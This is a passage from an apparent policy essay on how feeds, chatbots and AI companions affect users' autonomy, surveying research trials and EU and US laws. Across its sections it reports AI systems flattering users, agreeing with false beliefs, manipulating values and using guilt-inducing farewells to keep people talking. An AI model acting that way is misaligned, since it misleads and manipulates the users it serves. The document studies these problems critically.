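A prototype already exists that could tell Marta her clips have moved from cooking to quitting. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. The extension periodically summarises what someone has been watching and suggests a preference, such as seeing fewer video-game clips, which the user can accept or ignore. If Marta asked for fewer clips about quitting, the extension would remove some from her feed and add other videos. It would also imitate a viewer with that preference so that YouTube's algorithm adjusted its recommendations.

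In a ten-day trial with 15 people, some used the version with prompts and others used one that left them to open the settings themselves. People who got prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the others, or about one change in total. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49% of the prompted group's feeds and 20% of the other group's. Both groups found their version about equally easy to use. The trial was tiny, and it tested whether feeds matched people's wishes, not whether people judged anything better. But it suggests that people ignore settings partly because nothing reminds them they exist.

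Another reason may be that the controls don't do much. In 2022 researchers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons with data from more than 20,000 volunteers. Pressing "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. Some people therefore steer their feeds indirectly. Participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) lingered on posts to signal interest, and some talked loudly about a topic, hoping the app was listening.

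Companies can also make a control tiresome to use. Facebook and Instagram switched Dutch users back to the personalised feed whenever they reopened the app, until a court ordered Meta to keep their choice. Fabbri (2026) points out in *Ineffective by design* that nobody knows whether people will use the improved control. In August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for outside experts to find out how often people use such settings.

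### Ranking by what people say they want

The formula that ranked the two library posts mostly predicts what Marta will do. A platform could instead predict whether she would say she wants to see posts like these. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) simulated such a feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the top ten posts from the engagement-based feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Users said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on those answers.

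By this standard, Twitter's own ranking did poorly. Users valued the posts it chose only slightly more than the newest ones (by 0.06 standard deviations) and valued the political posts it chose less (by 0.18). Those political posts also expressed much more anger. The simulated feed contained less anger and less hostility between parties, but nearly all of the drop in partisan content came from removing posts by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side was about as common as before.

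Giving people what they say they want can therefore leave them with less of an outside perspective. Marta might well say she doesn't want to hear from the councillor who defends the library plan. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between posts a user valued equally by choosing the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without narrowing in this way. But they had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and nobody used the feed.

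People could also rank posts by values they care about. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model labels the values each post expresses, and users decide how much weight each value gets. People could tell the resulting feeds apart from their usual X feed. This method comes closer to respecting second-order desires, because Marta could give weight to something her clicks don't show. But people's ability to tell the feeds apart doesn't show whether she would judge any better after a month of using one.

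### Ranking by approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides of an issue approve of. The invented figures below show how it could reorder the two library posts if the plan had as many supporters as opponents.

| Post | Approval among the plan's supporters | Approval among its opponents | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget article | 50% | 45% | 47.5% | **45%** |
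| Angry clip | 10% | 90% | **50%** | 10% |

Ranked by average approval, the clip comes first. Ranked by the lower figure, the article wins easily.

In rough outline, one of the five rankings in the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable. On its own, this ranking didn't significantly reduce hostility between the parties, but two others did. One moved constructive posts up and insults and outrage down, and the other filled up to 15% of the feed with news from reliable outlets.

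The five rankings together made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.04 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the extra news and from a ranking that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage did not significantly worsen people's experience, so it did best overall.

Bridging also has a weakness as a source of outside perspective. Approval from both sides is a reasonable test of whether a post is civil, but it works poorly for finding posts that tell people something they have missed. If a reporter discovers that a property company is paying for the campaign to close the library, the campaign's supporters will dislike the story. It will therefore score badly, even though they are the people who most need to read it.

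### Explaining a recommendation

Brown argues that users need explanations of what their feeds show them, as well as control over it. Farah, who took the conservative posts in her feed as evidence about herself, would learn little from a message that "users like you" watched these videos. She would need to know whether "like you" referred to her behaviour, her location or both, and how much each counted.

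Engineers can try to show users why a system recommended something by adding an explanation after the system has made its choice, or by building the system from parts that people can interpret. An explanation added afterwards may not reveal much about how the system works. Interpretable parts are hard to use in the most sophisticated recommenders, because the patterns these systems rely on are too complex to put into a sentence.

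The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to deferring to an algorithm about one's own mind. Doyle argues that a prediction based on what similar people do can't settle what someone believes or wants, because that is up to the person. Doyle accepts that this objection applies only to people who take the prediction at face value without considering other evidence. Brown points out that Ellie House, the journalist whose Netflix recommendations made her wonder whether she was bisexual, didn't take them at face value. This seems right, but Brown's argument about what explanations could do hasn't been tested in a trial.

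Control and self-discovery can also conflict. If House had chosen everything she saw, she might never have come across the series that prompted her question. One participant in *PILOT* (2025), which tested several ways of controlling a feed, wanted about 10% of the algorithm "not really listening to me". Brown proposes that the system show users what it has detected and then ask them about it. Marta's app could tell her that she often watches the same videos as people who have changed careers, and ask whether she wants more of those videos.

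### Letting someone else do the ranking

Middleware is independent software that ranks posts in place of the platform. For example, a group of universities could offer a feed that favours reliable sources, and Marta could add it to her existing account. The largest working example is on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. When a user opens an independent feed there, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed's operator and gets back a ranked list of posts, as *Paper Skygest* (2026) explains.

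Bluesky has more than 45 million users and over 100,000 of these feeds. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 people who create them and two developers who build the tools. The creators were unpaid hobbyists who lacked Bluesky's detailed data on how people used their feeds, and few had the skills to build anything sophisticated. Most feeds just collect posts that contain certain keywords. Power had also become concentrated in a new place. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) found that a single tool hosted about 86% of the feeds.

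Independent feeds meet one condition for an outside perspective, because the company behind Marta's main feed didn't select their posts. But she could easily choose a feed called "Escape the Office" and end up in a bubble she picked herself. She would probably gain more from a feed run by someone whose judgement she respects on a subject she knows little about. Middleware also means sharing user data with many small operators, some of whom may not keep it safe.

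### Making people think first

Assistants are easier to redesign than feeds because they can hold back an answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" on 199 people, who had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. In one version, people had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, and in others they had to wait for it or click to ask for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the system simply gave its suggestion with an explanation.

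People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. These designs also mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need the help least.

Asking users questions can help them spot bad reasoning better than explaining it to them. In 2023 Valdemar Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether the reasons given for various claims really supported them. Some got an AI explanation of what was wrong with the reasoning, some got the same point as a question, and others got no help. Those who got questions were better at spotting bad reasoning than either of the other groups. If a user says her manager is a bully because he criticised her report, an assistant could ask whether everyone who criticises a report is a bully.

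In the most realistic trial, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practise maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a tutoring version that gave hints but not answers, or no chatbot. The students then took an exam without AI.

| Group | Practice score compared with no chatbot | Exam score compared with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
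| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The tutor prevented the harm but didn't make students better at maths when they worked without it. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, which fits the evidence that people are bad at noticing such effects in themselves.

All three experiments used tasks with answers that researchers could mark, unlike Marta's decision to quit. Thinking first should still help her, since she would have her own view to compare with the chatbot's. But it takes time, and she won't want to answer three questions before finding out when the library closes. It makes sense to ask users to think first only when a question depends on their values or on evidence that only they have.

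### Less flattery, and a memory people can edit

Developers can train a model to separate what is true from what its user believes. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google did this in 2023 with invented examples in which a user gave an opinion on a claim that was clearly true or false. The opinion was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the model could do well only by ignoring it. A small amount of this training made models noticeably less sycophantic on new questions.

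Other training goals can undo this. When Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer in 2025, the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on various tasks, and they agreed more with users' false beliefs, especially when users sounded sad. A company that makes its assistant friendlier therefore has to test it for flattery again. Flattery can be avoided, since some of the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested hardly ever agreed inappropriately.

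Memory is a harder problem, since the notes that make an assistant useful can also make it more likely to agree with its user. If Marta can see that her chatbot has saved "finds her manager difficult", she can delete it and keep the notes about her savings and lease. A better design would ask her before saving a judgement about another person and show which notes it used in an answer. No trial seems to have tested whether people who can inspect their chatbot's memory make better decisions, and few people may bother to look.

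### An assistant that works like a tutor

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, proposes that personal assistants in general should ask users questions. Koralus thinks modern life involves so many complicated choices that people will need AI to act effectively, but that an assistant that frames every choice for them could become a kind of "autocomplete for life", in which they lose their autonomy even though they keep their agency.

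Koralus's solution depends on what makes a changed opinion someone's own. Koralus argues that people aim for judgements that would survive a suitable range of further questions, a state he calls *erotetic equilibrium* (from the Greek word for questioning). If a question helps someone reach that state, the resulting opinion is their own, no matter who asked the question. Suppose a hungry man in a hurry is about to order fish from a good restaurant nearby. The delivery app shows him what is most popular in his area, and he orders that instead because he is afraid of missing out. The app told him nothing false, but his choice wouldn't survive a moment's thought about what he wants from dinner.

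A good philosophy tutor makes sure that students have faced the main questions about a subject, often without revealing what the tutor thinks. An assistant could do the same for Marta. It might ask how long her savings would last, whether a transfer would solve the problem, and what she missed after leaving her last job. She could answer all three and still decide to quit. The assistant shouldn't keep asking indefinitely, because too many questions lead to paralysis, and Koralus holds that people only need to respond to relevant questions when they come up.

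An assistant that asks questions can still steer users through the questions it chooses, as a salesman can. Koralus accepts this and says that the assistant must itself seek the truth, using questions that communities of inquirers have learned to ask. This condition is demanding, and users can't easily check whether an assistant meets it.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues, who work at Google, address this gap in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). They argue that people should trust AI systems that gather and produce knowledge only if the systems are demonstrably competent, make claims that others can test and prove wrong, and show intellectual virtues. They also propose technical records of where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to manage without AI. The sanctuaries matter most here because an assistant could be perfectly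 trustworthy and still leave Marta unable to judge anything without it, which Koralus's tutor is meant to prevent. Neither paper tests its proposal on users.

### Companions that let people go

The Stanford workshop report by Linthicum and six co-authors recommends that AI companions give people practice for human relationships rather than replace them. Anthropic co-organised the workshop, and people from OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI took part. They disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should allow and about when protecting adults becomes paternalism.

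Making it easy to leave a conversation is the least controversial change. When Marta says good night, Theo should say good night back. De Freitas's experiments showed that guilt-inducing farewells keep people in a conversation, and these farewells have no obvious benefit to the user. Limits on when Theo can message first are similar. He could send his lunchtime messages only if Marta asked for them, and stop if she didn't reply.

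Limiting a chatbot's affection is trickier, because toning down a very affectionate companion could strengthen users' attachment. Kirk and colleagues varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was in trials with 3,532 people, and attachment was strongest when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking. With repeated use, people enjoyed the conversations less but showed growing signs of attachment. A company that wanted to reduce dependence would have to measure it directly, because neither the amount of affection nor users' enjoyment reliably indicates it.

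A companion could also encourage relationships with other people, for example by helping Marta plan what to say to her sister and then suggesting that Marta ring her. This fits the idea of practice, but it could annoy someone who has nobody to ring. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, lists prolonged conversations and weak ways of disengaging among the design features associated with emotional risks, but reports little evidence so far that such features cause harm across the population. Knox and colleagues likewise present the links between companions' traits and lost autonomy as hypotheses to test.

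### What developers promise and what their models do

Two leading developers have published documents describing how they want their models to treat users' judgement. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. The foundation of this value is faithfulness to human intent, and the Spec normally treats a person's instructions as the clearest sign of what she values. In its constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves, which includes "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude". Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn programming.

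Both approaches have problems that the philosophers identified. If Marta asks a chatbot to tell her she is right to quit, her instruction may not reflect what she values. A test based on what she would endorse on reflection handles that case better, but long use of the chatbot may have influenced what she would endorse.

Written principles don't guarantee how a model will behave. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users heavily, although the company's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other safeguards. It hadn't specifically tested for sycophancy before the release, and users in small trials had seemed to like the new version.

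Later that year Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues tested how well assistants supported human agency, for instance by asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. Support was low to moderate, and Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. Newer models still fall short, since every model Conlon and Schwardmann tested in 2026 favoured the user's leaning. These tests measure what models write. To find out whether a model fosters independent thinking, a developer would have to test its users after they stopped using it, as Bastani's team did with students.

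### Does protecting autonomy just steer people somewhere else?

A feed has to show some post first, and an assistant has to start its answer somewhere. Sunstein argues on similar grounds that "choice architecture", the arrangement of options that influences what people choose, is inevitable, so objecting to it in general makes no sense. If he is right, a design that protects Marta's autonomy also steers her towards something its designers prefer.

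Koralus thinks that calling choice architecture inevitable stretches the word "architecture" too far. Many old cities grew without a plan, and calling their layout "urban planning" doesn't make planning inevitable. Wording also makes little difference to many choices. He concedes that some defaults are unavoidable because people can't consider every option.

But even if every design influences people, some can leave more to the user than others. If an app asks Marta whether she wants more or fewer clips about quitting, she can see the influence, choose either answer and change her mind next week. If the app hid the clips for her own good without telling her, she could do none of these things, even if the result was better. Asking her still isn't neutral, because the question draws her attention to quitting rather than to some other habit.

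Ranking posts to reduce political hostility is a harder case. Participants in Stray and colleagues' experiment had consented, but a platform that used such a ranking for everyone would change the political feelings of millions of people who hadn't. The researchers accept that this raises serious ethical and political questions. A platform could avoid some of them by making the ranking optional, but then most users would probably never select it.

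### Would a company adopt any of this?

A company that earns money from attention has a reason to keep engagement-based ranking. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who designed feeds for imagined people suspected that platforms use engagement measures because these suit the business, not because they reflect what users value.

Changing the ranking may reduce use less than companies fear, though. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings reduced daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and increased it by about 19 seconds on X. X's existing feed made users more hostile to each other, and apparently still didn't maximise the time they spent there. These figures cover only desktop computers, and a company with hundreds of millions of users might not consider 22 seconds trivial.

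The incentive problem looks worse for assistants. People in Cheng's experiments preferred a chatbot that took their side, and people in Buçinca's gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best. If a company tested an ordinary chatbot against one that asks questions, and judged them by how many users returned the next week, it would probably drop the one that asks questions. Charging a subscription wouldn't necessarily help, because someone who can't make decisions without her assistant is unlikely to cancel it. Schools and employers may be better customers for chatbots that ask questions, since they care whether people can do the work themselves.

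Independent services can avoid the pressure to maximise engagement, but then they need another source of money. The feed creators that Zhou and colleagues interviewed paid for servers themselves, and they disagreed about whether to earn more than their costs.

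## May people be protected from influences they prefer?

Laws can protect people from some influences they enjoy without telling them what to enjoy. Such laws are easiest to justify when they protect children, or when they make companies respect choices users have already made. It is much harder to justify taking a flattering chatbot away from an adult who knows it flatters. Most current laws don't do this, but several rely on disclosure, which seems to have little effect.

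Companies have little reason to adopt designs that users like less, so lawmakers may have to require them. If a law stopped Marta's chatbot from praising her plan to quit as brave, she might well want the old version back, because people rate flattering chatbots more highly than critical ones. The law would then protect her autonomy by overruling her choice.

### The case for leaving adults alone

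Overriding adults' choices for their own good is called paternalism. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrain a competent adult to prevent harm to others, but that "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". One of Mill's reasons was that people know and care more about their own lives than any official does. A regulator might know how feeds affect people on average without knowing whether Marta should quit her job.

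People may also want someone else to decide for them. Patients let their doctors choose their treatment, and a nun may vow lifelong obedience because it expresses what she values most. If a nun is allowed to give up that much control, it seems odd to forbid Marta to let a chatbot choose her dinner, or even her career. Marta makes decisions all day at work, and in the evening she may want clips that require no effort and a companion who takes her side.

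A paternalist government would also have to decide which of Marta's wants are really hers. In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know people's "real" selves can bully them in the name of those selves. Officials once commonly blamed homosexuality on bad influences. To protect Ellie House, officials with that view could have blocked the Netflix recommendations that helped her realise she was bisexual. Governments also have interests of their own, and Marta's council might want to use such a power to suppress the angry clip about its library plan.

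These are good reasons not to let officials decide which of people's wants are real, but they are a weaker defence of today's feeds. Mill valued free choice partly because choosing exercises people's judgement, and he thought little of anyone who lets the world choose his plan of life. He would probably have tried to argue Marta out of her scrolling, but he wouldn't have banned the app.

### Protecting a choice without making it

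Mill allowed an exception that fits personalised media quite well. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. If Marta likes her chatbot's praise only because she takes it for an honest opinion, correcting that mistake wouldn't override her preference.

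Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that the problem lies in the conditions under which people choose, and that companies' advantages in power and information help make manipulative and addictive designs possible. A law can limit those designs without favouring any content. For instance, it could require an app to keep whichever feed Marta selects, without specifying which one. But this argument doesn't justify intervening if she learns how the chatbot was trained and still wants the flattery. In that case, the law should probably let her have it.

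Another reply appeals to second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. When an app enforces at one in the morning the limit Marta set at breakfast, it helps her act on one of her own desires over another. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, similarly argues that enjoying a service doesn't show that people want companies to keep testing how to hold them online for longer than they intended. The danger is that lawmakers will guess what people want to want. They don't have to guess if the law makes apps obey the limits users set for themselves, but a law that shut every app at midnight would treat everyone like Marta, including a nurse who has just finished a late shift.

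Changing a default is a milder option. In 2003 the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues used the term "asymmetric paternalism" for rules that help people who would otherwise make mistakes, while doing little harm to everyone else. If autoplay were off by default, people who like it could turn it on with one tap.

Mill excluded children from his principle. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an "open future", meaning that adults should keep important options open until children can choose for themselves. This supports stronger protection for a ten-year-old, but the case is less clear for a seventeen-year-old, who will soon have an adult's right to make bad choices.

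### What the laws demand

The main laws differ in whether they require companies to tell users something, offer them a choice or stop doing something.

| Law | Main demand | Kind of rule | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | Remind users that they aren't talking to a human | Disclosure | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Disclose that a companion is AI where users could be misled, with extra protections for minors | Mostly disclosure | In force since January 2026 |
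| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 | Explain rankings and offer a feed without profiling | Disclosure and choice | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Don't use deceptive or manipulative interfaces | Ban | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Don't use certain harmful manipulative techniques | Ban | In force since February 2025 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Stop using listed deceptive designs and let users switch off addictive features | Ban and choice | Proposed in November 2026 |
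| EU KIDS Act | Don't design chatbots in ways likely to make minors emotionally dependent | Ban | Proposed in September 2026 |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976 | Don't give minors personalised "addictive" feeds without parental consent | Ban with an exception | Passed in 2024; New York's feed rules apply 180 days after the state finalises its regulations |

### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

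New York requires companion operators to remind users that they are not talking to a human when a conversation starts and at least every three hours if it continues. California requires a notice where a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Every three hours, operators there must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Both states require companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that new transparency rules took effect in the EU on 2 August.

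Disclosure rules leave everyone's options open, so they are the easiest to defend against the charge of paternalism. But Marta already knows that Theo is software. Under New York's rule, she could talk to him for two hours and fifty minutes every evening and see only the opening notice. In Cheng's experiments, telling people that advice came from an AI didn't reduce the effect of its flattery. A notice that the chatbot tends to agree with its users would at least address a mistake people make, though warnings about biased writing assistants haven't stopped the assistants from shifting people's opinions.

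An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavier use. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that the final law does let people harmed by violations sue companies without waiting for a regulator.

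### The Dutch case against Meta

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one ranking that doesn't use profiling, but they don't have to make it the default. Users must be able to change their choice directly and easily. In 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, arguing that the company made this choice hard to find on Facebook and Instagram and then ignored what users chose. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), people who chose the feed without profiling also lost direct access to features such as private messages.

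On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option without profiling easy to reach and to keep a user's choice when she moved to another part of the app or closed it. Fabbri explains that the court held that opening a different section doesn't show that someone wants to go back to profiling. Making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

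Meta argued that any order should last only until the Dutch election that month, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them on 6 January 2026 for all but about 4% of users, who had to wait until at least mid-March. Before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, but said it would contest that finding in separate proceedings.

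The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders in March, in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). The penalty for disobeying them was €100,000 a day, and the court doubled the maximum from €5 million to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta's 2024 revenue was about $165 billion, or roughly €10 million every half hour. The court also rejected some of the group's complaints, finding that users could understand the small arrow that opens Instagram's menu of feeds.

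Bits of Freedom spent months checking whether Meta had complied with the court orders, which cover only users in the Netherlands. By August, Meta appeared to be following all of them, according to the group's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will decide whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

The case shows that a right to choose can change a product, but only if a determined organisation enforces it. It doesn't show that the change improves anyone's judgement, and on X, switching the algorithm off didn't reverse its apparent effects on opinion. The courts instead protected the choice as part of people's freedom to gather information, which matters even if few people use it, just as a right to see one's medical records matters to people who never ask for them.

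### An off switch for addictive features

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and member states still have to consider it. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 covers features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and engagement streaks, and would mostly require companies to provide an off switch. A Chinese news report, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), says the draft also covers AI that simulates relationships to keep people talking.

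The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it could disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that users will again have to opt out themselves, as they do with cookie banners. She points out that 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design in a public consultation wanted the features to be opt-in. That figure leaves out people who opposed action, so it is weak evidence of what most users want. But the evidence that people rarely change their settings suggests that an off switch will help far fewer people than turning the features off by default would.

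ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, and that a law against "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. The first objection matters less for autonomy than it may seem, because Marta can spend more time on an app than she wants to without having a disorder. The second is stronger, because somebody has to decide which hours count as lost. The Commission includes the value of lost time in its estimate that the proposal would prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers.

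The proposal would also treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A company could therefore break consumer law by unfairly keeping Marta on its app, even if she bought nothing.

### Bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulation whether or not people like it. It applies if an AI system

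1. uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques,
2. aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision,
3. causes them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and
4. causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to deceive, as DLA Piper (2025) notes in a summary of the draft guidelines, so it could cover a system that learned to manipulate people during training. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

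A chatbot that secretly worked to make Marta spend her savings on a worthless course could well meet all these conditions. Theo's guilt-inducing goodbyes probably wouldn't, because staying up another twenty minutes isn't significant harm, even if the minutes add up over a year. Roeingh (2026) says in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the drafters didn't have relationships with chatbots in mind. The harm condition keeps the ban from covering ordinary persuasion, but it also excludes most of the slow influence that worries philosophers like Graff.

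The Digital Fairness Act would add a list of ten banned interface designs, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks that existing law often already prohibits these designs, but that regulators have had to prove unfairness case by case, with poor results. A clear list should be easier to enforce, and companies couldn't justify a listed design by letting users turn it off.

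It is less clear that the proposal would stop the advert that reached Marta on a low Sunday evening. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on personalised advertising doesn't contain one. Under the proposal, circumstances can make anyone vulnerable, but only if they are grave enough to impair the person's judgement. Marta's low mood might not qualify, though the broader ban on manipulative interfaces could still apply.

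### Stricter rules for children

The KIDS Act would go further for minors. Providers of companion and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, the chatbots couldn't reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety requires it.

Roeingh points out that a companion chatbot can tell a child that it missed her and promise always to be there, without any single message looking harmful. The company would have to predict what months of such messages might do. Some evidence supports the limit on memory, because saved profiles make chatbots more agreeable. But in a five-day trial with adults, personalisation didn't make people feel closer to a chatbot. The safety exception matters because a chatbot that forgets may miss something important, such as a child's mention of suicide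 the night before.

New York and California instead restrict the feed itself and let parents decide whether a minor may have a personalised one. This respects parents' authority more than a complete ban would. But a gay teenager with hostile parents might have particular reason to want a feed that finds people like him, and he would need his parents' permission. There is no good evidence yet that such laws improve teenagers' judgement.

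### Free speech

The First Amendment is the main legal obstacle to these rules in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform exercises protected editorial judgement when it selects and ranks posts by its own content standards. The Court left open whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds only to what users do. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block SB 976's main limits on feeds, partly because a personalised feed may or may not express anything, depending on how it works. However, it blocked a rule that would have hidden "like" counts from minors by default.

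This distinction makes some sense. An editor who puts the library story first is telling readers that it matters, while Marta's video app may only be predicting what she will watch. But users have free-speech interests too, not only companies. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state hadn't shown that the games caused harm. A limit on personalised feeds removes no posts and lets teenagers search for whatever they like, so it restricts less than that ban did, although few people will find a post that no ranking shows them.

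Age limits also create problems for adults, who may have to prove their age before they can read or speak. France's parliament passed a ban on social media for under-15s in July 2026. The Constitutional Council then halted it over free expression, privacy and age checks, according to the same Chinese report.

Whether a law should restrict chatbots depends largely on what it would require officials to judge. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* reports that critics call the proposed ban "Orwellian". A ban on flattery would be particularly hard to enforce without censorship. If Marta's chatbot, Theo, agreed with her that the council was corrupt, an official would have to decide whether the accusation was fair. To enforce a ban on guilt-inducing goodbyes, the official would only have to check how Theo responds when Marta says good night.
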